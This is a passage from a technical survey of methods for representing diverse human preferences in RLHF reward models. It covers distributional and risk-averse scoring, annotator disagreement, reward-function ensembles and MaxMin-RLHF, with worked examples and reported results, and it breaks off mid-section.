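A *risk-averse* rule scores a response by both its average and how badly it might turn out. The researchers applied one to 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe response and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. With the categorical model, this fell to 13.4% when the researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Harmful responses tend to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so their distributions are wide and their 1st percentiles are low.

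The improvement came from the scoring rule. When scored by its average, the categorical model preferred the harmful response in 32.1% of pairs, more often than the ordinary model did. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with or without risk aversion, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

For A, B and C, the choice of rule decides the outcome, even with a perfect distribution:

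| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | 10th percentile | 30th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.82** | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.10 | **1.00** |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.16 | **0.61** | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The minority makes up the lowest 20% of A's distribution. The 10th percentile falls within that part and selects B, as maximin does. The 30th percentile falls among the majority and selects A, and would do so even if A were worth nothing to the minority. A percentile doesn't reflect how badly a group smaller than itself is served, so a developer who picks one is also deciding how large a group must be to count.

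The shape of the predicted distribution matters too. A model that predicts only a mean and variance would replace A's two clusters of opinion with a bell curve of the same mean and width. The 30th percentile would then be 0.63 for A and 0.69 for C, so the choice would switch to C.

Subtracting the standard deviation takes some account of a group of any size, but it penalizes a response for unusually high rewards as well as unusually low ones. Suppose a fourth response were worth 0.6 to the majority and 1.0 to the minority. Compared with B, it would leave nobody worse off and one person in five much better off. But its mean minus one standard deviation is 0.52, so B would win with 0.60.

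Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several pessimistic rules from one formula:

adjusted reward = −β log E[e^(−*r*/β)]

Here E is the average over the predicted distribution and β is the weight of the KL penalty in policy training. The formula approaches the plain mean as β grows and the worst case as β nears zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. In the chatbot example, it selects A at β = 10, C at β = 1 and B at β = 0.05. Hahami and colleagues use the formula for a different purpose. They treat the distribution as the reward model's uncertainty about the right score, and use pessimism to stop a policy from exploiting the model's errors.

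### Detecting disagreement between annotators

Mixing two sets of instructions creates artificial disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had several annotators for each pair of responses. Annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs to look for likely causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

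They then tested whether reward models could tell divisive pairs from agreed-upon ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair people agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5. For models that output a single score, they treated a small gap between the two rewards as a sign of disagreement. "Accuracy" is how often a model correctly predicts an annotator's preference.

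| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean-and-variance, original DPL loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, revised loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five-way rating classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

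The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing at finding disagreement, even when trained on every annotator's label. DPL's original loss did a little better at this but was much worse at predicting preferences. Zhang and colleagues' revision closed most of the gap in predicting preferences by also using whether annotators preferred a response slightly or strongly, or considered the two equal. The revised model assigns each of these verdicts a range of differences in utility, such as less than 0.5 for a tie and at least 1.5 for a strong preference. It also allows for the same person giving similar scores to similar responses. The classifier learned directly from annotators' ratings on a five-point scale.

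An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest, but it may be enough to find prompts for people to check. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 produced a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. In each of those 21 cases, the benchmark's judge preferred the answer that complied.

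### What pairwise choices leave undetermined

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with mean-and-variance models, which is that pairwise choices cannot determine how good responses are in absolute terms or how large the standard deviations are. As with Bradley-Terry rewards, adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In these models, so does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number.

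Neither change affects which response to a prompt has the best mean minus one standard deviation, since all the scores move together. Both changes do affect comparisons with a fixed standard, such as a floor. When a dataset contains only two responses to each prompt, even the relative spreads are uncertain. If 80% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, a gap of 0.84 between the means and a combined variance of 1 fit the votes exactly, however that variance is divided between the two answers. If nearly all of it belongs to the blunt answer, the risk-averse rule picks the gentle one, and if nearly all of it belongs to the gentle answer, the rule picks the blunt one. A reward model can narrow the possibilities only by generalising from other prompts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons are also not enough to find types of annotator, and that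 people must rank at least three responses.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to collect two extra labels, or *anchors*, for individual responses. One records whether the response's utility is above a low threshold τ₁, and the other whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the probabilities of passing each threshold, then

*s* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and μ = τ₁ + *s* × *z*₁

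Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that passes the first with 84% probability and the second with 16% has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 1.

The anchors made reward models more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test. After training on MultiPref, a three-billion-parameter model scored 71.7% with the Bradley-Terry loss, 73.2% with means and variances, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. The anchors helped less on a second test, where the version with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. In another experiment, picking the best of several answers by a low percentile gave better results than using a higher one, according to another reward model.

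The weakness is the source of the anchors, which Fang and colleagues generated with an existing reward model or with language models acting as judges because preference datasets seldom contain such labels. The accuracy gains may partly come from information already in those stronger models. A single machine rating per response also doesn't show how much people differ. Anchors from many human raters would fit the mathematics better, but collecting them would cost money.

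### Distributions of any shape

If opinion on a response splits into two camps, a bell curve fitted to the ratings peaks between them, where there may be no ratings. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a technique from image generation that doesn't require choosing the distribution's shape in advance. They add random noise to known ratings and train a small network to predict the noise, given a language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one plausible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample from the distribution, which can have several peaks.

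On HelpSteer2, which has three to five human ratings per response, the diffusion model's samples matched those ratings better than a single fixed distribution used for all responses. The average distance between predicted and actual helpfulness ratings was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.03 for the fixed distribution. For correctness, the diffusion model was closer to the human ratings on this measure but further from them on two others.

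The predictions also had several peaks for 63.2% of responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, compared with 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other. So the model follows human disagreement to some extent, but it also often predicts separate camps when people nearly agree. With so few raters, some of the apparent camps in the human data could also be due to chance.

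Flexible distributions have brought only small practical gains so far. The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across the benchmarks, and an earlier model that assumes a bell curve averaged 66.1, though the two were trained on different data. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean reward when choosing among candidate answers improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

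### Disagreement, noise and ignorance

The main objection to all these models is that a wide spread may not mean people want different things. The same person may judge inconsistently, or the reward model may have seen too little data. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback, which more feedback would reduce. DPL is not meant to capture this uncertainty, and its distributions can stay wide however much data it has. But its definition of hidden context includes careless and inconsistent judgements, so the spread includes noise by design.

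Results from the diffusion model suggest that the spread of scores also reflects the model's own mistakes. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions with the most uncertain scores, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. Those problems have right answers, so the spread must have been tracking the model's errors. This helps catch errors but does little to show whose preferences a response neglects.

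The confusion can harm everyone. Suppose a response is worth 0.7 to everyone but is hard to assess, so judgements of it vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. A rule that subtracts one standard deviation scores it at 0.5 and chooses B, which everyone likes less.

A person's judgements can vary a good deal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where their first preference had been strong, and in 58.6% where it had been slight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which people had given very different scores to identical content in PRISM, the multinational dataset used for the country reward models. The researchers attributed 14 of these to preferences that people had constructed on the spot, and only one to a genuine preference that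 had not yet settled. The cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common inconsistency is.

Zhang and colleagues' list of causes suggests the opposite, since most of the disagreements they read had a sensible explanation. But they inferred the explanations from the responses and did not ask the annotators again. A reader can find a plausible reason for almost any choice, including one the annotator would reverse the next day.

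*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices can't show why annotators disagree. An even split could come from two lasting camps, from people who all choose at random, or from people who consider the responses equal but have to pick one. Asking the same annotators twice separates lasting disagreement from the rest. In both of the populations described at the start, 80% of comparisons favour the blunt answer, and two different annotators disagree 32% of the time. In one population, everyone picks the blunt answer four times out of five, so an annotator asked twice also disagrees with themselves 32% of the time. In the other, four annotators in five always pick it and the fifth never does, so nobody changes their answer. Subtracting the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives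 the lasting part, which is zero in the first population and 32 percentage points in the second. Letting annotators declare a tie reveals the forced choices.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated ones for every comparison, while real datasets have only a handful of labels per comparison. A developer could average the difference over many comparisons to learn how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset lasts, but this would not show which responses divide people. The calculation also assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, so annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

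## Sets of reward functions learned without group labels

A distributional reward model treats people's opinions of each response separately. A set of reward functions can link those opinions across responses, because each function ranks all the responses from one consistent point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) explains how to learn such a set from pooled votes, without knowing who cast each vote or which groups exist.

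### Matching the vote on every pair

Their *ensemble* consists of *k* reward functions with weights α₁ to α_*k* that add up to 1. To predict the vote between two responses, it adds up the weights of the functions that score the first one higher:

p̂(*y*, *y′*) = Σ α_*j*, over every function *j* with *r_j*(*y*) > *r_j*(*y′*)

Let *p*(*y*, *y′*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *y′*. The ensemble is perfectly *pairwise calibrated* if p̂ equals *p* for every pair. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − *p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model is at most ε.

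In the chatbot example, the majority ranks the responses A, C, B and the minority ranks them B, C, A. Two reward functions with these rankings, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, predict the vote share for every pair exactly. The majority's function alone would predict that the majority's choice gets 100% of the vote instead of 80%, an error of 0.04 per pair. Leaving out a group that makes up 5% of the population adds at most 0.0025 to the error, so a low error does not prove that the ensemble includes small groups.

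A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, since a developer could in principle give each person their own reward function and weight them all equally. For *m* responses to a single prompt, *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 functions are enough, or 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the true vote on every pair. No algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

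Approximate calibration needs far fewer functions. If we pick *k* people at random and give their reward functions equal weights, the expected squared error on a pair is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). At least one such sample must do as well as the average, so some ensemble of 25 functions has a squared error of 0.01 or less, however large the population. An error of 0.01 means missing the true vote by about 10 percentage points. The proof doesn't show how to find that ensemble, because nobody observes people's complete reward functions.

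Another theorem limits the weight on extreme views, or outliers. A function's *disagreement score* is the chance that it ranks a random pair differently from a random person. An outlier is a function whose score exceeds β times the lowest possible score plus a margin that is zero when calibration is perfect. For any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

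The pruning procedure is meant to drop functions that endorse behaviour most people would strongly reject, but its score measures only how unusual a view is. If every prompt divided people as the chatbot example does, the majority's function would score 0.2 and the minority's 0.8. At β = 3, any function that scores above 0.6 is an outlier, so the procedure would delete the minority's function, leaving only the majority's.

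### Fitting one function at a time

Searching for all the functions and weights at once would take too much computation. Halpern and colleagues therefore add one function at a time, a technique known as forward stagewise additive modelling. They train the first reward model on the share of votes each response received, where many developers would keep only the majority's choice. For each pair they then calculate the residual, *p* − p̂, and train the next reward model to minimise the average of

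(residual − σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)))²

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, a smooth substitute for a yes-or-no vote. After adding the new model, the method recalculates all the weights to minimise the ensemble's error, then repeats.

In the chatbot example, the first function would learn the majority's ranking and predict a 100% vote for A over B. The residual is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Since σ can't go below 0, it is closest to −0.2 when the second function scores B far above A. The same happens with the other two pairs, so the second function learns the minority's ranking. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0.2.

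The researchers fitted up to eight reward functions to each of four datasets, starting from Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The preferences in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, while those in the other datasets come from human votes.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Correlation between functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | −0.33 to 0.69 |
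| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | −0.06 to 0.43 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.22 to 0.50 |

The baseline for the ensembles was the best possible single reward function, which ranks every held-out pair as the majority does. On a pair where the majority's share is *p*, this function's error is (1 − *p*)². Ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at about six functions.

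The comparison is demanding because no real model knows the majority's choice in advance. But an ensemble can also beat this baseline without learning anything. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights predict an even split on every pair, which gives an error of (*p* − 0.5)². On average, this is lower than the baseline's (1 − *p*)² whenever the average majority is below 75%. That is true of MultiPref and, narrowly, of HelpSteer2, so the results on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are better evidence that the method works.

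The comparison also considers only which of two responses a single reward function scores higher, although a Bradley-Terry model predicts probabilities. On A, B and C, such a model could have an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.04 for the majority's ranking. Halpern and colleagues count only the order of the rewards because a policy trained with a weak KL penalty nearly always gives the higher-scoring response, however small the gap.

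The correlations in the table measure how similarly the functions in each ensemble ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. Most of the correlations are low, but badly trained functions would also correlate weakly, so low correlations do not show that each function represents some group of people. In the published examples, the functions' top-ranked responses differ more in tone and emphasis than in substance. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown ranked a cautious, neutral answer highest. The researchers used these top-ranked responses as a stand-in for training a policy on each function.

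### Representation and protection

A developer who did train a policy for each function could use the set in several ways. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users answers from all the policies, merging those answers into one, choosing the policy that suits each user, or drawing a policy at random for each request in proportion to its weight. Random draws give every view its proportional share of the answers. In the chatbot example, this means A 80% of the time and B 20%:

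| Method | Majority | Minority | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| A 80% of the time, B 20% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Always C | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| A for the majority, B for the minority | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The minority gets its favourite answer one time in five and its least favourite the rest of the time. Always giving C would more than double the minority's utility and lower each majority member's by only 0.07, but the random draws never produce C because it is nobody's favourite. If the minority were 1% of the population, its average utility would drop to about 0.11, while C would still give it 0.45.

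Proportional representation gives a group influence according to its size, whereas protection, through a floor or the maximin rule, depends on how badly off the group is. A calibrated ensemble doesn't contain the information needed for protection, because calibration uses only the order in which each function ranks responses. A developer could still apply the maximin rule to the functions' scores, but training doesn't put those scores on a common scale.

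Halpern and colleagues do not want a model to mirror the population, even accurately, on highly contested questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### Which choices belong together

Pooled votes also aren't enough to determine which reward functions people have. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, C, B, another 20% rank them C, A, B, and the last 20% rank them B, A, C. The vote on every pair is 80 to 20, the same as in the original example, but nobody in this population ranks A last. An ensemble built on these rankings would also be perfectly calibrated for the original population, but it wouldn't show that one in five people in that population rank A last. Random draws from it would give A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each.

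Infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes, so Halpern and colleagues look for any one that fits. In this case, knowing which choices came from the same person would distinguish the two populations. Someone who prefers B to C and C to A must rank A last, and the second population contains no such person.

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of distributional reward models, which predict only a separate *marginal* distribution for each response. Suppose responses X and Y are each worth 1 to the same half of the population and 0 to the other half, while Z is worth 0 to the first half and 1 to the second. All three have the same distribution. Giving X and then Y serves the first half twice and the second half never, while giving X and then Z serves everyone once, but a distributional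 model makes the same predictions for both sequences. The researchers accept that this does not matter when a system gives a single answer and the only concern is how widely opinions of it vary.

Their alternative, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), treats every recorded choice as a test that a reward function passes if it ranks the pair the same way. They prove that, if the choices contain no errors, the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal with respect to these tests. POPL looks for such policies, or for the reward functions behind them, with a procedure called *lexicase selection*:

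1. Start with a pool of random candidates and shuffle the recorded choices.
2. Remove every candidate that fails the first choice, then every one that fails the second, and so on. Skip any choice that all the remaining candidates fail.
3. When one candidate is left, or the choices run out, copy a survivor into the next pool.
4. Shuffle again and repeat until the next pool is full. Then add small random changes to the candidates and start over.

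When two choices conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so different shuffles favour different views. But the shuffle also separates choices made by the same person. Suppose the pool contains all six rankings of A, B and C, and the data contain many anonymous comparisons of each pair. One selection might take "A over B" from someone in the majority and "C over A" from someone in the minority, producing the ranking C, A, B, which nobody holds. The procedure would choose the minority's real ranking in fewer than 2% of selections, compared with 20% if it shuffled people instead of single choices. POPL relies on limits to the candidates' complexity to make it hard for one function to combine the choices of people who disagree.

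This works in simple cases. In a small grid world where half the simulated annotators wanted an agent to use the top door and half the bottom one, POPL found a policy for each group, while a rival method found only one. For language models, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on pairs of safe and harmful responses from *Distributional Preference Learning*. POPL's average score was higher for the harmful response in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Using the 10th percentile of its functions' scores lowered POPL's rate to 15.0%. The categorical distributional model still did better with its own cautious rule, at 13.4%. POPL's advantage is that it adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

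### Placing each person in a space of rewards

Other methods directly use information about which choices came from the same annotator, without needing the annotator's age, country or politics. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced *variational preference learning* (VPL), in which a network takes a few of a person's choices and estimates a vector *z* that summarises their taste. The reward model then scores each response *y* as *r*(*y*, *z*). Training adjusts both the network and the reward model to predict the person's choices, with a KL penalty that keeps the estimates of *z* close to a standard distribution.

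Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on a dataset with two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. With Llama 2, VPL's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 47.2% for a Bradley-Terry model and 49.5% for a distributional one. With four simulated users and the smaller GPT-2, VPL's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for Bradley-Terry. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so methods that give a response the same score for every user had little chance of doing well.

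They also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different people, so they replaced each reward with the probability that the person would prefer the response to a random alternative. This is effectively a Borda count for one person, and it gives everyone's rewards the same range, however much they care. On this scale, C is worth 0.5 to both groups in the chatbot example, while A and B are each worth 0 to one of them, so the maximin rule would choose C even though the original utilities favour B.

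*Low-rank reward models* are simpler. They learn a small number of shared reward functions, or *bases*, and describe each person by a list of weights:

*r_n*(*y*) = *w*_*n*1 × *v*₁(*y*) + … + *w*_*nK* × *v_K*(*y*)

Here *v*₁ to *v_K* are the bases and the weights belong to person *n*. These weights can place someone anywhere between the bases, whereas clustering would assign each person to one of a few reward functions. Adding a person requires only *K* new weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them.

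### Letting the reward functions vote

Freedman uses low-rank models as a jury. A language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, the developer fits weights for new jurors and keeps the bases fixed. This takes little work, but it can't represent a new concern unless some combination of the old bases expresses it.

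The test used simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Freedman chose the weights by hand to reflect broad assumptions about each period. Twenty comparisons per juror were enough to recover between 86% and 91% of their pairwise rankings. The experiment compared the Borda count with three other rules:

- *Plurality* picks the answer with the most first places.
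- *Instant-runoff voting* repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places.
- *Copeland's method* picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because language models tend to produce near-identical answers, which could otherwise split the vote.

Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine. A jury drawn equally from all three centuries did so for only one question in three. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often chose the 16th-century jury's favourite answer, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century jury's.

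None of these rules protects a small minority. With a jury that is 80% majority and 20% minority, all four rules select A every time. The minority gets 0.10, half of what it would get from random draws, even though it is fully represented on the jury.

### Learning from an anonymous crowd

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a method loses without annotator identities. The system controls simulated vehicles and robots instead of producing text. It represents each recorded sequence of actions as a vector and, for each comparison, subtracts the rejected sequence's vector from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction and its opposite serve as reward bases, since some people may want what others dislike. A new user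 compares a few pairs of sequences, and the system gives more weight to the directions that predict the user's choices.

The researchers trained one version with annotator identities and one without. In the hardest tasks, each simulated user wanted a kitchen robot to do one particular job, such as opening the microwave:

| Possible jobs | Accuracy, with identities | Accuracy, anonymous | Success rate, with identities | Success rate, anonymous |
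|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

Without users' identities, the reward model still predicted their choices fairly accurately, well above the 50% to 55% accuracy of a single pooled model. But the trained robot's success rate, meaning how often it did what the user wanted, fell sharply. With four jobs, it was lower than the 10% that VPL achieved with identities. In a simpler task, reaching for one of several targets, the anonymous version came much closer to the version with identities, with an average reward of 28.6 compared with 31.7.

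Kalra and colleagues describe the anonymous results as competitive, which is fair for the predictions and the simpler tasks. The kitchen results give reason for caution about the other studies of reward ensembles, most of which report how well the functions predict choices but never train a language model on them.

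## Training for the worst-off group with MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues trained language models with MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a reward model for each group and then trains a single policy to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the least. They also proved a theorem about how badly ordinary RLHF can serve a small or unusual group.

### How far one reward model misses a group

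The theorem measures disagreement by *total variation distance*. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between two groups' preference rates. In the chatbot example, everyone in the majority prefers A to B and nobody in the minority does, so the distance between the groups is 1. A reward model fitted to the pooled data learns a rate of 0.8, which is 0.2 from the majority's rate of 1 and 0.8 from the minority's rate of 0.

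When there are more than two groups, the proof compares a group *u* with some reference group *j*:

ε = distance between *u* and *j* − largest distance between *j* and any group other than *u*

If *u* supplies a share η of the feedback, the pooled rate differs from *u*'s own rate by at least ε × (1 − η). For the minority in the example, this bound is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which equals the actual gap.

Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a bound on the *alignment gap*, which is how much better a group would do, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, with a policy trained only for that group:

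alignment gap ≥ λ / (64β²L) × ε(1 − η) / D²

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and D is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. λ is zero if any of those features is redundant, and L is 1 divided by the lowest probability the policy gives to any response. The guaranteed gap is larger when the group is smaller or more distinctive, and when the KL penalty is weaker.

The theorem applies only if ε is above zero, meaning *u* must be farther from *j* than every other group is. This condition can easily fail, for example if a developer divides the minority into men and women with identical tastes. Both halves are then equally far from the majority, so ε is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, although the pooled rate is still 0.8 away from both. An earlier step in the proof weights the distances by group size and gives the correct 0.8, but the final formula replaces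 the weighted average with the largest distance.

Even when the condition holds, the bound is too small to be useful for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. A policy has to give some of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, which makes L enormous and the guaranteed gap practically zero. The last step of the proof also omits a square, and the corrected formula would contain (ε(1 − η))², which is even smaller. The theorem helps explain what makes the problem worse, but developers can't use it to estimate how large the problem is.

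Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. However, the alignment gap compares RLHF with a policy made for one group, and MaxMin-RLHF also gives everyone the same policy, so it can leave a gap too. When MaxMin-RLHF selects B, each member of the majority gets 0.4 less than from A.

### The two algorithms

The first algorithm sorts annotators into groups while fitting a reward model for each group. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm then alternates between two steps:

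1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. The first reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The product is 0.216 for the first model and 0.168 for the second, so the algorithm puts the annotator in the first group. This requires a record of which choices came from the same person, but no other information about the annotators.

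The second algorithm trains the policy to maximise

the lowest value, over all groups *u*, of: average reward *r_u* − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

At each step, every group's reward model scores the current policy's answers. The algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to increase that group's reward.

If the chatbot starts by giving A, B and C equally often, the majority gets an average reward of 0.82 and the minority gets 0.38. The first update therefore uses the minority's reward model and makes A less likely. Without a KL penalty, training would continue until the chatbot always gave B, where both groups get 0.6.

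### Tests with simulated annotators

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. They simulated annotators, 80% of whom preferred positive reviews and 20% of whom preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this test doesn't show what the method does when groups want incompatible things.

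The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, a chatbot with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the annotators. There were three pairs of groups:

- One group wanted answers that a primary-school child could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- One group wanted concise answers, and the other wanted very informative ones.
- One group wanted friendly, funny answers, and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

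Each pair of groups had 60 simulated annotators for training, 30 per group. The clustering algorithm assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds. The task was fairly easy because everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction.

The researchers then varied the relative sizes of the two groups in the first pair and fitted a single reward model. When the groups were the same size, it predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, 45.2% at six to one, and 42.0% at ten to one, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

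A developer could easily miss this failure, because overall accuracy on a test set with the same ten-to-one mixture would be 68.9%, slightly above the 68.6% that the balanced model gets on a balanced test set.

The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, preferred the trained model's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's. The ratios describe the data used to train the single reward model, and the second group in each pair is the minority.

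| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 52.1% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

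Compared with the ten-to-one model, MaxMin-RLHF raises the expert group's win rate by 15 points. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its rewards from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the balanced single reward is the fairer baseline. Balancing the data accounts for 6.9 of those points and MaxMin-RLHF for the other 8.0. Averaged over the three minority groups, balancing adds 7.5 points and MaxMin-RLHF another 4.3, so most of the average improvement comes from balanced data, which a developer who knows the groups can achieve by reweighting the comparisons.

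The maximin rule may not account for all of the remaining 4.3 points either, because MaxMin-RLHF also replaces one reward model with two. Training a policy on the plain average of the two rewards would separate these effects, but the researchers did not report doing this. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) suggests that separate rewards can make a large difference. Learning a reward for each cluster of preferences raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. The two minorities gained 27.6 and 32.8 points and the majority only 7.3, so the majority apparently went from best-served to worst-served.

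The win rates in the table are also imprecise. Each comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about seven points, and the expert group did worse at two to one than at six to one. But MaxMin-RLHF beat the balanced single reward for all six groups, which is some evidence that the gain is real. It also beat the original model for both the friendly and the unfriendly group. Those two win rates add up to more than 100%, so GPT-4 must sometimes have picked the same answer under opposite instructions, probably because the answer was better in other ways.

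### When the worst-off group is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025). They repeated the film-review test with different proportions, and the minority needed to be about 20% of the annotators before its results came close to the majority's. The maximin rule gives a small group's reward model great influence over training, but that reward model is trained on little data. The bound on its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the bound for a group that supplies 1% of the data is about ten times as large as it would be if the group supplied all the data.

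Their remedy is for the groups' reward models to share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, with separate weights for each group. This resembles the low-rank reward models in the previous section. They tested it on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The scores show how well the trained policies satisfied the minority, according to the formulas that defined its taste:

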